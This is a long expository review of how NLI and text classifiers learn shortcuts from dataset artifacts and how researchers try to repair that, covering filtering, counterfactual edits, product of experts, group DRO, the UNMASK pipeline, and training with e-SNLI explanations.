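Gardner and colleagues tested whether models use these weaker correlations too by giving single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a similar model trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. Real inputs never look like this, as the researchers acknowledge, so the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

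### Objections to the test

Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a test based on correlation alone cannot identify the correlations that make a model brittle. Suppose a restaurant's customers like its pizza and dislike its sushi, so that 80% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive. With enough reviews, the test flags both "pizza" and "delicious". But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive, whereas changing "delicious" to "greasy" does not. The correlation between "pizza" and positive reviews may well reverse at a restaurant with better sushi, but it is much harder to imagine this happening with "delicious".

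A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four short reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so *z* is zero for all of them. Yet replacing either word in a review with its counterpart, such as "very" with "not", changes the label.

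Schwartz and Stanovsky use the example to show that balancing single words isn't enough. A model could memorize that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would require adding "very good" as a negative review, "not good" as a positive one, and so on, after which the data would contain nothing to learn. In general, a dataset balanced for every combination of words, up to the length of its longest text, has no information about the labels. Some degree of balancing may remove the shortcuts and leave the task intact, but Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone knows how to find it.

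They also doubt that anyone should want to. Texts leave out most of what readers need to understand them, so readers fall back on what is usually true, such as that people are pleased to receive a gift or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, so a model would make mistakes if it relied on them alone, but it would be worse at understanding ordinary text if it had never learned them.

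The word "animal" in SNLI shows how hard it is to separate artifacts from knowledge. The workers' writing habits tied it to entailment, but Gururangan and colleagues point out that a dog is an animal, and a model needs to learn such inferences. Most examples that contain the artifact also give the model correct information.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a more useful distinction, based on what would happen if someone changed the text:

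necessity = the probability that the label would change if the feature were replaced, in examples that have both the feature and the label

sufficiency = the probability that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither

A director's name in a film review scores low on both. Negation in NLI is often necessary but not sufficient, as in the earlier pairs about loving dogs and cats. The same is true of word overlap. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence makes the pair neutral. But many pairs with complete overlap are not entailments.

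Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that it isn't sufficient, and concede that almost everything in language is spurious by that definition. Their work is valuable for its other measure, necessity, which separates features a model should ignore, because they are never necessary, from those it should keep using in combination with the rest of the text.

The two cases call for different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that shouldn't affect the label, such as a director's name, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label. Designing either kind requires an opinion about what the label depends on, which supports Eisenstein's conclusion that finding harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task. The *z* test is best used to list possibly harmful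 correlations for people to judge.

### Filtering and balancing

The simplest repair is to delete the examples that a model can label from a shallow cue. Gururangan and colleagues warn that this can create a new artifact. Suppose that "no" occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 800 are contradictions, 100 are neutral and 100 are entailments. After the contradictions are deleted, a model can learn from the remaining 200 that "no" rules out contradiction, which is even less true of English than the original correlation.

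They suggest balancing artifacts across labels instead. Keeping only 100 of the 800 contradictions would balance "no", but it would discard 700 sound examples. "Nobody" occurs almost only in contradictions, so balancing it would remove the word almost entirely from the data.

Filters can also work without a list of words. Dataset cartography, for example, records how a model's confidence in the right label varies during training and keeps the "ambiguous" examples, where it varies most. Earlier research had found that models trained on these examples generalize better. Gardner and colleagues applied their test to the ambiguous part of SNLI, after balancing the labels, and compared it with a random sample of the same size. The ambiguous part had far fewer suspect words, whether the correlations were weak or extreme.

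Adversarial filtering goes further and discards examples that an existing model solves easily. Developers of several common-sense tests used it, and Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race. The first models scored 59% on SWAG, 47% on HellaSWAG and 79% on WinoGrande. Within a year or two, larger models reached 86%, 93% and 90%, and developers responded with new datasets and more aggressive filters. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this as a sign that stronger models find subtler spurious correlations, but the scores could equally be explained by models getting better at the task. They argue more convincingly that a filter that uses a strong enough model will also remove examples that the model solves for good reasons.

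Developers can balance a dataset by adding examples. Each question in VQA, a collection of questions about pictures, originally came with one picture. For the second version, the developers added another picture for which the same question has a different answer. A model that always gives the usual answer to a question like "Who is wearing glasses?" can't be right about both pictures.

Joshi and colleagues tested how balancing affects an irrelevant feature, "!!" at the end of a MultiNLI hypothesis, and a necessary one, word overlap. For each feature, they divided the examples into two groups, equalized the labels within each group, trained a large RoBERTa on one group and tested it on both. With "!!", accuracy was about the same in the two groups. With overlap, models trained on balanced high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap had not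 predicted the label in their training data.

They think the two groups of entailments require different knowledge. Inferring "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week" requires only the knowledge that "whole" and "entire" mean the same thing. Inferring "He stays in a cold place" from "He lives in the northern part of Canada" requires the knowledge that northern Canada is cold. Training on one group alone is a harsher condition than ordinary balancing, which keeps both. The experiment still shows that breaking the correlation between overlap and the label doesn't give a model everything it needs for the pairs where overlap misleads.

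### Editing the data

Another way to add examples is to make small edits to existing ones. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people edit texts just enough to change their labels. Each edited text shares most of its words with the original, so those words no longer predict the label in the combined data.

Whether this works depends on which words the editors change. Take a word that they leave in place, in a task with two labels. Let *q* be the share of its occurrences with the first label before editing, and *s* the probability that an edit changes the label. Among the edited texts, the share is:

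*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*s*

For a correlated word, this equals one half only if *s* is one half. If *q* is 80% and every edit changes the label, the share among the edited texts is 20%. The correlation has reversed, and the data are balanced only when the edited texts are combined with the originals. Words that the editors swap to change the label can stay correlated with it in both sets.

Gardner and colleagues prove a more general version, under assumptions that they admit no human editor will meet. They advise changing the label about half the time, regardless of which words are being edited, and running the *z* test on the result. They checked two sets of edits from earlier research. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median rate of label changes per word was 0.43. Many words in the original questions were associated with the answer "yes", but almost none were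 in the edited ones. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many suspect words as the originals.

The film reviews may be less of a failure than this suggests. Someone who turns a good review into a bad one has to replace "wonderful" with something like "dreadful", and both words then fail the test because of what they mean. Still, Huang, Liu and Bowman, whose 2020 paper Gardner and colleagues cite, reported that adding edited examples to SNLI training data did not improve generalization.

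### Product of experts

Changing the training leaves the data as they are. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a deliberately limited model that can use only a known shortcut. They then train the main model together with this bias model, in an arrangement called a product of experts. For each label, they multiply the probability *p* from the main model by the probability *b* from the bias model, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

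combined probability of a label = *p* × *b* / (sum of *p* × *b* over all labels)

Training computes the loss from the combined probabilities of the bias model and the main model, but adjusts only the main model. Afterwards the researchers use the main model alone.

The effect is to reduce what the main model can gain by learning the shortcut. Cross-entropy pushes up a model's score for the right label in proportion to 1 minus the probability of that label. Suppose the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each of three labels a third. Trained alone, it receives a push of 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 on every example. In a product of experts, the combined probability at this point equals that of the bias model:

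| Example | Bias model's probability for the right label | Push on the main model |
|---|---|---|
| The shortcut gives the right answer | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The shortcut gives a wrong answer | 0.05 | 0.95 |

An exception to the shortcut now counts nine and a half times as much as an example that follows it. This could make a large difference in MultiNLI, where very few pairs contradict the lexical overlap rule.

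For NLI, Clark and colleagues built the bias model from five measures of the overlap between the two sentences. They compared the product of experts with plain reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by 1 minus the probability that the bias model assigns to the correct label.

| Training of BERT | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 83.5% |
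| Product of experts | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Product of experts with learned trust | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| The same with a penalty | 66.2% | 84.0% |

The simplest method did best. All the results varied a good deal between runs, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that each beat ordinary training.

The last two rows are attempts to deal with a flaw in the product. Multiplying the two probabilities is correct if the surface features and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known. Bayes' rule then gives, for equally common labels:

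*p*(label | whole text) ∝ *p*(label | rest of the text) × *p*(label | surface features)

Clark and colleagues deliberately made this assumption fail. They put a token at the start of each hypothesis that usually gave away the label, and another at the end that showed whether the first was reliable. The bias model saw only the first token. When the second token marked the first as unreliable, the main model learned to cancel the bias model's contribution. Used alone on new data with random first tokens, the main model was then biased against the label the first token suggested, giving that label a probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

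To fix this, the researchers let the main model learn how much to rely on the bias model for each example. This removed the reversal and brought the average to 34.5%. But on other data, the main model learned to ignore the bias model and use the shortcut itself, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage that.

### Working with groups

Other methods group the training examples by both the label and the suspect feature. The film reviews would form four groups: positive and negative reviews, each with and without exclamation marks. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020, minimizes the highest of the groups' average losses instead of the average loss over all examples.

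In the earlier example, the classifier that relied on the exclamation mark had an average loss of 0.199. Almost all its mistakes were in two small groups, positive reviews without the mark and negative reviews with it. In those groups it gave the right label a probability of 0.05, which is a loss of 3.00. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 in every group. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, so it ranks this constant classifier above the shortcut, while ordinary training ranks them the other way round because it minimizes the average. Neither classifier is the goal, but to improve on the constant one under group DRO, a network has to find something that works in all four groups. A large network can instead memorize the small groups, and its training loss is then low everywhere, which leaves group DRO nothing to correct.

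Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued in 2023 that retraining a network's last layer is enough. If the earlier layers already extract the information the task requires from a text, only the weights that turn it into a label need correcting. Researchers therefore freeze the earlier layers and fit a new last layer, in effect a logistic regression, on a smaller dataset in which all groups are the same size. This takes far less computation than retraining the whole network.

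Joshi and colleagues tried erasing suspect features from the network's internal representations, using a method that repeatedly removes whatever allows a simple classifier to detect the feature. Erasing "!!" did little harm, but erasing word overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on the high-overlap pairs that are not entailments, which debiasing is supposed to help. A model can't work out what an overlapping pair means without any trace of which words the sentences share. For the same reason, several debiasing methods left word overlap about as easy to detect as before, and this doesn't show that they failed.

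### UNMASK

All these methods start from a shortcut that somebody has already identified. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava released in August 2026, is an attempt to automate the process, from finding shortcuts to retraining the model.

The method begins by showing a large language model batches of training examples without their labels and asking it for surface patterns. Each proposal must include a one-line program that checks whether a text has the pattern, for example whether the hypothesis contains a negation. This produced 625 proposals from 5,000 MultiNLI pairs. Removing duplicates and programs that didn't match their descriptions left 172.

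UNMASK then splits the examples into two parts and keeps a pattern only if it is statistically associated with a label in both. It measures the association by the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The odds ratio between negation in the hypothesis and the contradiction label was 2.86. Ten patterns went on to the next stage, including three versions of word overlap and one for hypotheses much longer than their premises.

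The third step is to check whether a trained classifier uses each pattern. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The one-line program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the correct label has not changed. In a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their label. UNMASK treats the pattern as a shortcut if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by a statistically significant amount that averages more than three percentage points. Removing the various kinds of overlap lowered BERT's probability for entailment by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered its probability for contradiction by 8 points.

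By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. RoBERTa's probabilities hardly changed for three patterns that BERT relied on, such as a premise with "and" or "but" followed by a hypothesis with "never" or "always". So a correlation in the training data doesn't have to become a shortcut in the model, and two models can learn different shortcuts from the same data.

Ravuru and Srivastava draw the same lesson from the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, which combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Neither model passed the test for using it, but the evidence is weaker here. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation did, so the models must have failed the test because the effect was not statistically significant. The pattern occurs in only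 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to tell whether the models use it.

Every pattern examined in film reviews also passed the check, five in one dataset and eight in another. All were groups of words like "superb" or "worst", with odds ratios averaging about 5, and rewriting reviews without them changed the probabilities by less than one point. The rewritten reviews had to express the same opinion, presumably in other words, so the classifiers could evidently recognize the opinion without them. All of these words would count as artifacts under the definition of Gardner and colleagues.

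In the last step, the one-line programs sort the training data into balanced groups without human labeling. Ravuru and Srivastava then compared several debiasing methods, each with three random seeds. BERT did best on HANS with a variant of the product of experts that also gave more weight to rare groups. It scored 65.0%, 12.6 points more than with ordinary training, and lost at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI. RoBERTa gained 4.1 points on HANS and reached about 78.6%.

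The debiased BERT ended up close to the one that Clark and colleagues had trained with the product of experts. Its gain looks more than twice as large because its ordinary version started at 52.4% on HANS and theirs at 62.4%. That 10-point difference between two ordinary versions of BERT was nearly as large as the effect of the repair.

UNMASK also did well on a second task, deciding whether online comments are toxic. Classifiers for this task often treat the mention of an identity, such as Muslim or gay, as a sign of toxicity. The usual measure is accuracy on the worst-scoring of 16 groups of comments, one toxic and one non-toxic group for each of eight identities. Ordinary BERT scored 59.0%. Retraining its last layer on UNMASK's groups raised this to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-labeled groups. UNMASK was not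 given patterns to look for, but it found them for six of the eight identities, all except "male" and "female".

No method was best at both tasks. Retraining the last layer did not help on NLI and lowered BERT's MultiNLI score by 3.4 points, and the product of experts was well behind on toxic comments. RoBERTa, which relies less on word overlap than BERT, had a lower worst-group score than BERT after ordinary training on the comments. More pretraining had evidently weakened the word-overlap shortcut but not the one in the comments.

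The first two steps of UNMASK can also examine a kind of data used to train today's chat models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the two steps to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, and found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals predicted which answers counted as better in some categories. They did not check whether any reward model uses these patterns.

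### What a repair requires in advance

Each method requires some information about the shortcut it is meant to weaken. The product of experts needs a model that captures the shortcut and little else. Group DRO needs the suspect feature marked in every training example, and last-layer retraining needs a dataset balanced with respect to that feature. UNMASK supplies these automatically, but only for patterns that fit into a one-line program. It can't find a shortcut that depends on topic, style or meaning. Its edits may also change more than the pattern itself, so the measured effects are upper limits.

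The results can also depend on how much the researchers know about the test. Clark and colleagues tried their methods on the distracting sentences that Jia and Liang had added to SQuAD paragraphs. Their bias model picked the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the question, and the best method raised the F1 score from 42.5 to 48.3. When the bias model also left out pronouns and numbers, which the added sentences never shared with the question, the score rose to 51.8. Someone who didn't know how the test had been made would have no reason to leave them out. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty by looking at test results, because they had no other data on which the shortcut failed. They state this openly, but a company preparing for unknown conditions could not choose the strength this way.

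A repair also depends on the training examples available. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues added a token that almost never matched the right label, so a model could use it to rule out one label. The bias model gave the right label a probability of about one half in nearly every example, so reweighting treated all examples alike. It achieved little, reaching 70.4% accuracy on new data, compared with 77.3% for the product of experts.

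The methods that shift weight towards exceptions also have a drawback, because the main model learns less from the examples that the shortcut already solves, and many of these are good examples. Suppose the premise mentions a dog and the hypothesis mentions an animal. If the bias model could predict the label from the word "animal", the main model would get little training signal for learning that dogs are animals.

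It can even be unclear how much needs repair. Joshi and colleagues tested ordinary models on two sets of non-entailment pairs with high word overlap, one from HANS and one from MultiNLI. BERT got 12.9% right on the HANS pairs and 82.5% on the MultiNLI pairs, while a large RoBERTa got 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on MultiNLI. HANS requires the model to handle constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, including passives and words like "probably", so a low score can reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap. A debiasing method that only shifts weight among MultiNLI examples can't teach a construction that those examples hardly contain.

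For necessary features like overlap and negation, Joshi and colleagues expect better knowledge of language to help more than balancing the data. They suggest that large models prompted with a few examples could avoid the problem of biased training sets. Schwartz and Stanovsky also recommend moving away from fine-tuning on large datasets, and using models that can ask for clarification or decline to answer. However, examples in a prompt can also strengthen a shortcut, as they did for the largest Llama 2 on HANS.

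## The view that models should learn from explanations

Almost every repair in the previous section requires a person or program to identify a shortcut first. Camburu doubts that this can keep up with the problem, because a large dataset may contain far more complicated correlations than researchers have found, these may be hard to spot, and nobody is sure how best to deal with one after finding it. Camburu and colleagues propose telling the model why each label is correct, hoping it will then rely less on correlations unrelated to that reason.

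### What an explanation adds to a label

People learn from explanations as well as from examples. Camburu cites psychological research by Lombrozo and others, which found that explanations help people form categories and generalize. Another study she cites found that people benefit greatly from reading explanations before they act in an unfamiliar environment. Explanations might likewise give a network a better starting point for learning a task.

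The weak point in the analogy is that a person who reads an explanation already understands the language. The networks in the *e-SNLI* experiments started with only pretrained word embeddings and had to learn to write explanations from the same examples that were supposed to teach them the task.

Another argument, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that an explanation can carry more information than a label. In the film reviews with exclamation marks, the label "positive" fits both the rule about recommendations and the rule about punctuation, while "Positive, because the reviewer recommends the film" fits only the first. An NLI label, which is one of three options, carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, and a sentence of a dozen words can carry many times that. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, call labels the minimum possible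 supervision for learning a task.

Camburu and colleagues chose free text over marked words because marking words doesn't show how they are related. Suppose a model marks "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". A reader can't tell whether it has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or even whether it paired "woman" with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors". Free text is also more practical than a formal language because workers can write it without training, users can read it, and researchers might one day extract explanations from existing text.

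Explanations can also supply knowledge that the examples lack. Camburu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers changed SNLI sentences so that they differed from training sentences by at most one word. Several accurate models did much worse on the changed sentences, but the performance of one that used an outside source of knowledge declined less. Most explanations in *e-SNLI* state the fact that connects the two sentences, so they could serve as such a source.

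### Penalizing the wrong input words

An older way to teach a model the reasons for a label is to mark the parts of the input that it should not use. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × (sum over marked features of slope²) + λ₂ × (sum of squared parameters)

The slope is the rate at which the sum of the classes' log probabilities changes as the feature changes. A slope of zero means a small change in the feature has no effect on this sum. λ₁ sets how much the slopes matter, and the last term is a common way of keeping parameters small.

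A logistic regression might output 0.95 for reviews with an exclamation mark and 0.05 for the others. If the mark counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the slope of the summed log-probabilities is about 5.3 in size, and its square is about 28. Using the mark lowers the average cross-entropy by 0.49. But with a λ₁ of only 0.02, the penalty is 0.56, so this classifier has a higher total loss than one that always outputs 0.5.

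Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on data with deliberate flaws. They added a gray square to pictures of handwritten digits. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. Without the penalty, a network scored 99.6% on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as on ordinary pictures. In another experiment, they combined measurements of flowers with unrelated measurements of tumors, so that either set could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered a network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but a network trained with the penalty did about equally well with and without them.

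Explanations of this kind can also reduce the number of training examples a network needs. On small artificial images that could be classified by either of two rules, one about the corners and the other about the top row, a network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy. When the penalty covered everything except the corners, the network needed fewer than 100. It always learned the corner rule by default, but the researchers could switch it to the top-row rule by marking the corners as irrelevant in about 5% of the examples.

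The penalty requires someone to mark the features the network should not use. Ross and colleagues also tried a version without annotations, in which they trained a network, then trained another with a penalty for relying on the same features, and so on. An expert could then choose among networks that use different rules. On the digits, the second network no longer relied on the gray squares. On the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, successive networks used different and mostly sensible words, but their test accuracy was unstable. The researchers did not try the penalty with human annotations on text.

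They also warn that marking is difficult when single features mean little by themselves. This is a serious limitation for NLI. The penalty allows the marks to differ between examples, so an annotator could mark "not" as irrelevant in one pair and leave it unmarked in another. But a mark cannot express how the word combines with the rest of the pair.

### How e-SNLI was collected

Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 workers on Mechanical Turk to explain the existing labels in SNLI. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and then wrote an explanation using them. The workers wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. (The paper gives an average of 860 explanations per worker, which would come to more than five million. The thesis has 86.)

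Workers were asked to write explanations that made sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" rather than "It cannot be inferred they are women." For entailment, they had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was not in the premise. For a neutral pair or a contradiction, one good reason was enough.

A program in the browser rejected some bad answers before workers could submit them. An explanation had to contain at least three words or punctuation marks, differ from both sentences, use at least half of the highlighted words and include some words that were not highlighted. Workers had to highlight at least one word of the premise for entailment and at least one in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, because many workers often pointed out details of the premise that the hypothesis lacked.

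Some workers copied the two sentences into a formula such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers listed these formulas and searched the dataset for explanations that differed from one by at most ten characters. They found matches in 11% of cases and collected new explanations for those.

Finally, they graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand. An entailment explanation that gave two of three necessary reasons received two thirds of a point. The error rate was 9.62% overall, 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral pairs and 9.38% for contradictions. Workers often gave only one reason for an entailment when several were necessary. In other cases, the hypothesis nearly repeated part of the premise, so workers had little to explain and just restated it.

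The checks improved individual explanations, but they could also make explanations for the same label more alike, since each label had its own highlighting rules. The original SNLI instructions had similarly made hypotheses with the same label resemble each other. Two examples in the paper are "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother" and "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." A reader can tell without seeing the sentence pairs that the first explains a neutral pair and the second an entailment.

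### Explanations written without the premise

To test whether artifacts are also enough to produce explanations, Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write an explanation from the hypothesis alone. They trained another, which read the hypothesis in the same way, to predict only the label. On the first 100 test examples, the label network got 66 labels right, while the explanation network scored 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit as before. The researchers concluded that correct explanations are about ten times as hard to produce from spurious correlations as correct labels. Camburu took this as evidence that models that give correct explanations are more reliable than models that give only correct labels.

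The tenfold gap between label and explanation accuracy does not measure resistance to artifacts. Random guessing gets about 33 of 100 labels right but almost no explanations, because an explanation requires many choices. If a correct explanation took six independent choices, and a network got each right 66% of the time, it would get all six right only 8% of the time, even though each choice was as easy to guess as the label.

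It is fairer to compare the hypothesis-only network with a similar network that reads both sentences. One such network got 80 of the same 100 labels right and earned about 28 points for explanations. Guessing would get 33 labels right. The network that read both sentences got 47 more than that, and the hypothesis-only network got 33 more, or 70% of the same gain. For explanations, the hypothesis-only network earned about a quarter as many points as the other network. So explanations do seem harder to guess from the hypothesis, but only by a factor of about three. This figure is rough because the sample was small and the researchers had chosen the network that read both sentences based on its labels, not its explanations.

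The remaining difference also has an obvious cause. Many explanations have to mention something in the premise, such as a man holding a stick, and a network that isn't given the premise can't do that whether or not it relies on artifacts. Where the premise is unnecessary, an explanation may be as easy to guess as the label. Hase and Bansal print an *e-SNLI* example with the hypothesis "A blonde baby" and the explanation "Not all babies are blonde." A network could learn to produce a similar explanation for any hypothesis that adds a hair color.

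An ordinary NLI model receives both the premise and the hypothesis. It could choose "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "nobody", then use the premise to compose a suitable explanation. The experiment cannot rule this out, because it tested explanations from a network that was not given the premise.

### Predict-and-explain

Camburu and colleagues built two kinds of self-rationalizing model. In the first, which they call predict-and-explain, a network turns each sentence into a list of 4,096 numbers, *u* for the premise and *v* for the hypothesis. It then combines them with their differences and products:

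*f* = [*u*, *v*, |*u* − *v*|, *u* × *v*]

A classifier uses *f* to choose the label. A separate part of the network, the decoder, uses *f* to write the explanation one word at a time, starting from the label. It receives the correct label in training and the classifier's label in testing. The loss combines both tasks:

L_total = α × L_label + (1 − α) × L_explanation

L_label is the usual cross-entropy. L_explanation sums the cross-entropy of every word in the explanation, so it is much larger. In testing, the decoder's loss averaged about 2.36 per word, or 28 for a twelve-word explanation. Guessing among three labels gives a loss of 1.10. The researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and got the best label accuracy with 0.6. Even at that setting, the explanation contributes about 11 to the total and a guessed label only 0.66.

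Despite their large share of the loss, the explanations had almost no effect on label accuracy, which averaged 83.96% over five runs, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations. The difference is well within the variation between runs. The researchers present this as good news because the model can justify its answers without losing accuracy, but the result is less encouraging for the idea that explanations teach the task.

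For the 80 test examples that the model labeled correctly, only 34.68% of its explanations were correct. Yet its explanations scored 22.40 on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with human-written text, almost the same as the 22.51 for one worker's explanation compared with two others. The decoder had learned the style of the explanations much better than their content.

Nothing in this design makes the label depend on the explanation. Both losses adjust the part of the network that computes *f*, so learning to explain can add useful information to *f*. But only the label loss trains the classifier that takes *f* as input, and that loss is just as low if the classifier keeps relying on "nobody" or "sleeping". Camburu recognizes the converse problem, that the decoder has no access to the classifier's inner workings and may generate an explanation that doesn't match how the classifier chose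 the label.

### Explain-then-predict

The other design, explain-then-predict, reverses the order. One network reads the two sentences and writes an explanation. A second network, trained separately, reads only this explanation and chooses the label. The researchers tried the first network with and without attention, a mechanism that lets the network look back at individual words in the sentences as it writes.

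| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations, where the label is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | none |
| Predict-and-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict, without attention | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explain-then-predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Camburu and colleagues concluded that users lose a little accuracy but gain more assurance that a correct label is based on the right reasons. Part of the improvement in explanations came from how the researchers selected the networks. They chose the explain-then-predict networks for how well they wrote explanations and the predict-and-explain network for its labels.

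Explain-then-predict works only if the label can be inferred from the explanation, which is not always possible. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park." But most workers explained such contradictions differently, for example by writing that there cannot be no person in the park if a woman is there. A network given only the human-written explanations predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time.

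This high figure makes the design possible but also undermines the conclusion that Camburu and colleagues drew from it. If the wording of an explanation reveals its label, the first network can arrive at a label by any route, including a shortcut, and produce wording to match. The second network can then predict the label from the wording without using the argument. In one test example, firefighters come out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are putting out a fire inside it. The explanation garbled the premise and received no points, but it contained the phrase "doesn't imply", and the second network correctly answered "neutral".

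The second network may have reached 96.83% partly by using what the explanations said, because the content of a good explanation also indicates its label. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, tested the role of wording more directly. Their system has three text generators, each of which writes explanations for one label. Another network reads the sentences and the three explanations, scores each label and picks one. The researchers then replaced every explanation with a random one for the same label but different sentences. Accuracy fell only from about 91.6% to between 88.1% and 89.6%, depending on the version. The network had evidently used the explanations mainly to identify the label it was scoring, and had based its scores on the sentences.

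Kumar and Talukdar largely removed this loophole by adding mismatched explanations to the training data and teaching the network to give them lower scores. After that, accuracy fell to 35.3% or less with random explanations, which is about chance, but stayed near 91% with the proper ones. So researchers can make a label depend on more than an explanation's wording. The network might still judge the sentences for itself and merely check that the explanation mentions the same things. Kumar and Talukdar also acknowledge that their fix leaves room for other biases.

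### Results outside SNLI

If explanations teach a model to rely on the right reasons, it should do better on data from other sources. Camburu and colleagues tested predict-and-explain on SICK-E, an older NLI dataset, and on MultiNLI, without further training.

| Training on SNLI | SICK-E | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 53.27% | 57.00% |
| Labels and explanations | 53.54% | 57.16% |

Both gains are smaller than the variation between runs, and Camburu writes that they support no conclusion about whether explanations are useful. When the model predicted the correct label, its explanation was also correct 30.64% of the time on SICK-E but only 1.92% of the time on MultiNLI, where most explanations were nonsense or off topic. Even a large gain would not have proved that the model had stopped relying on shortcuts, because neither dataset was built to make a particular shortcut fail, and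 MultiNLI has artifacts similar to those in SNLI. Later researchers tested for shortcuts with challenge sets.

Another experiment gave a slightly better result. The researchers took the part of the network that turns a sentence into numbers and used it unchanged for ten other tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same. Training with explanations significantly improved the results on four tasks and worsened them on one. As a control, they trained a network to reproduce the two sentences instead of writing explanations, and it did worse on six tasks and better on two. The benefit therefore came from the explanations and not just from producing text. But it was small. Accuracy at judging opinions, for instance, rose from 88.46% to 88.78%.

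These networks predate BERT, so the designs might work better with pretrained models. Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt explain-then-predict, using GPT-2 to generate explanations and RoBERTa to predict labels from them. They compared it with their own system and with a RoBERTa trained only on labels. They trained all three on SNLI.

| Model | SNLI test | MultiNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, labels only | 91.49% | 79.29% |
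| NILE, before the fix | 90.9–91.1% | 74.8–77.1% |
| NILE, after the fix | 90.7–90.9% | 72.9% |
| Explain-then-predict | 86.22% | 56.11% |

Pretraining raised the SNLI score of explain-then-predict by 4.5 points, but the model still did much worse than RoBERTa without explanations, especially on MultiNLI. In this comparison, the models whose answers depended more on explanations lost more accuracy when the source of the text changed. This is probably because the generators had learned to explain only photo captions, and a model that relies on a bad explanation can choose the wrong label. Even when explain-then-predict chose the right label, its explanations were correct 92% of the time on SNLI but only 47% on MultiNLI.

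### When explanations help a model

Hase and Bansal reviewed several groups' attempts to train models to write free-text explanations as an extra task, and found that none improved performance on the main task. They call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without this affecting how well it does the main task.

One possible reason is that a pretrained model already knows most of what people would tell it. If it has learned from ordinary text that dogs are animals, explaining that to it adds nothing. To study explanations that do add something, Hase and Bansal invented a task with sequences of 20 numbers. The first number was a code for two pairs of numbers, and the second determined which pair to compare. The label was 1 if the first number of that pair occurred more often in the sequence than the second. Each explanation gave the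 two pairs for a code.

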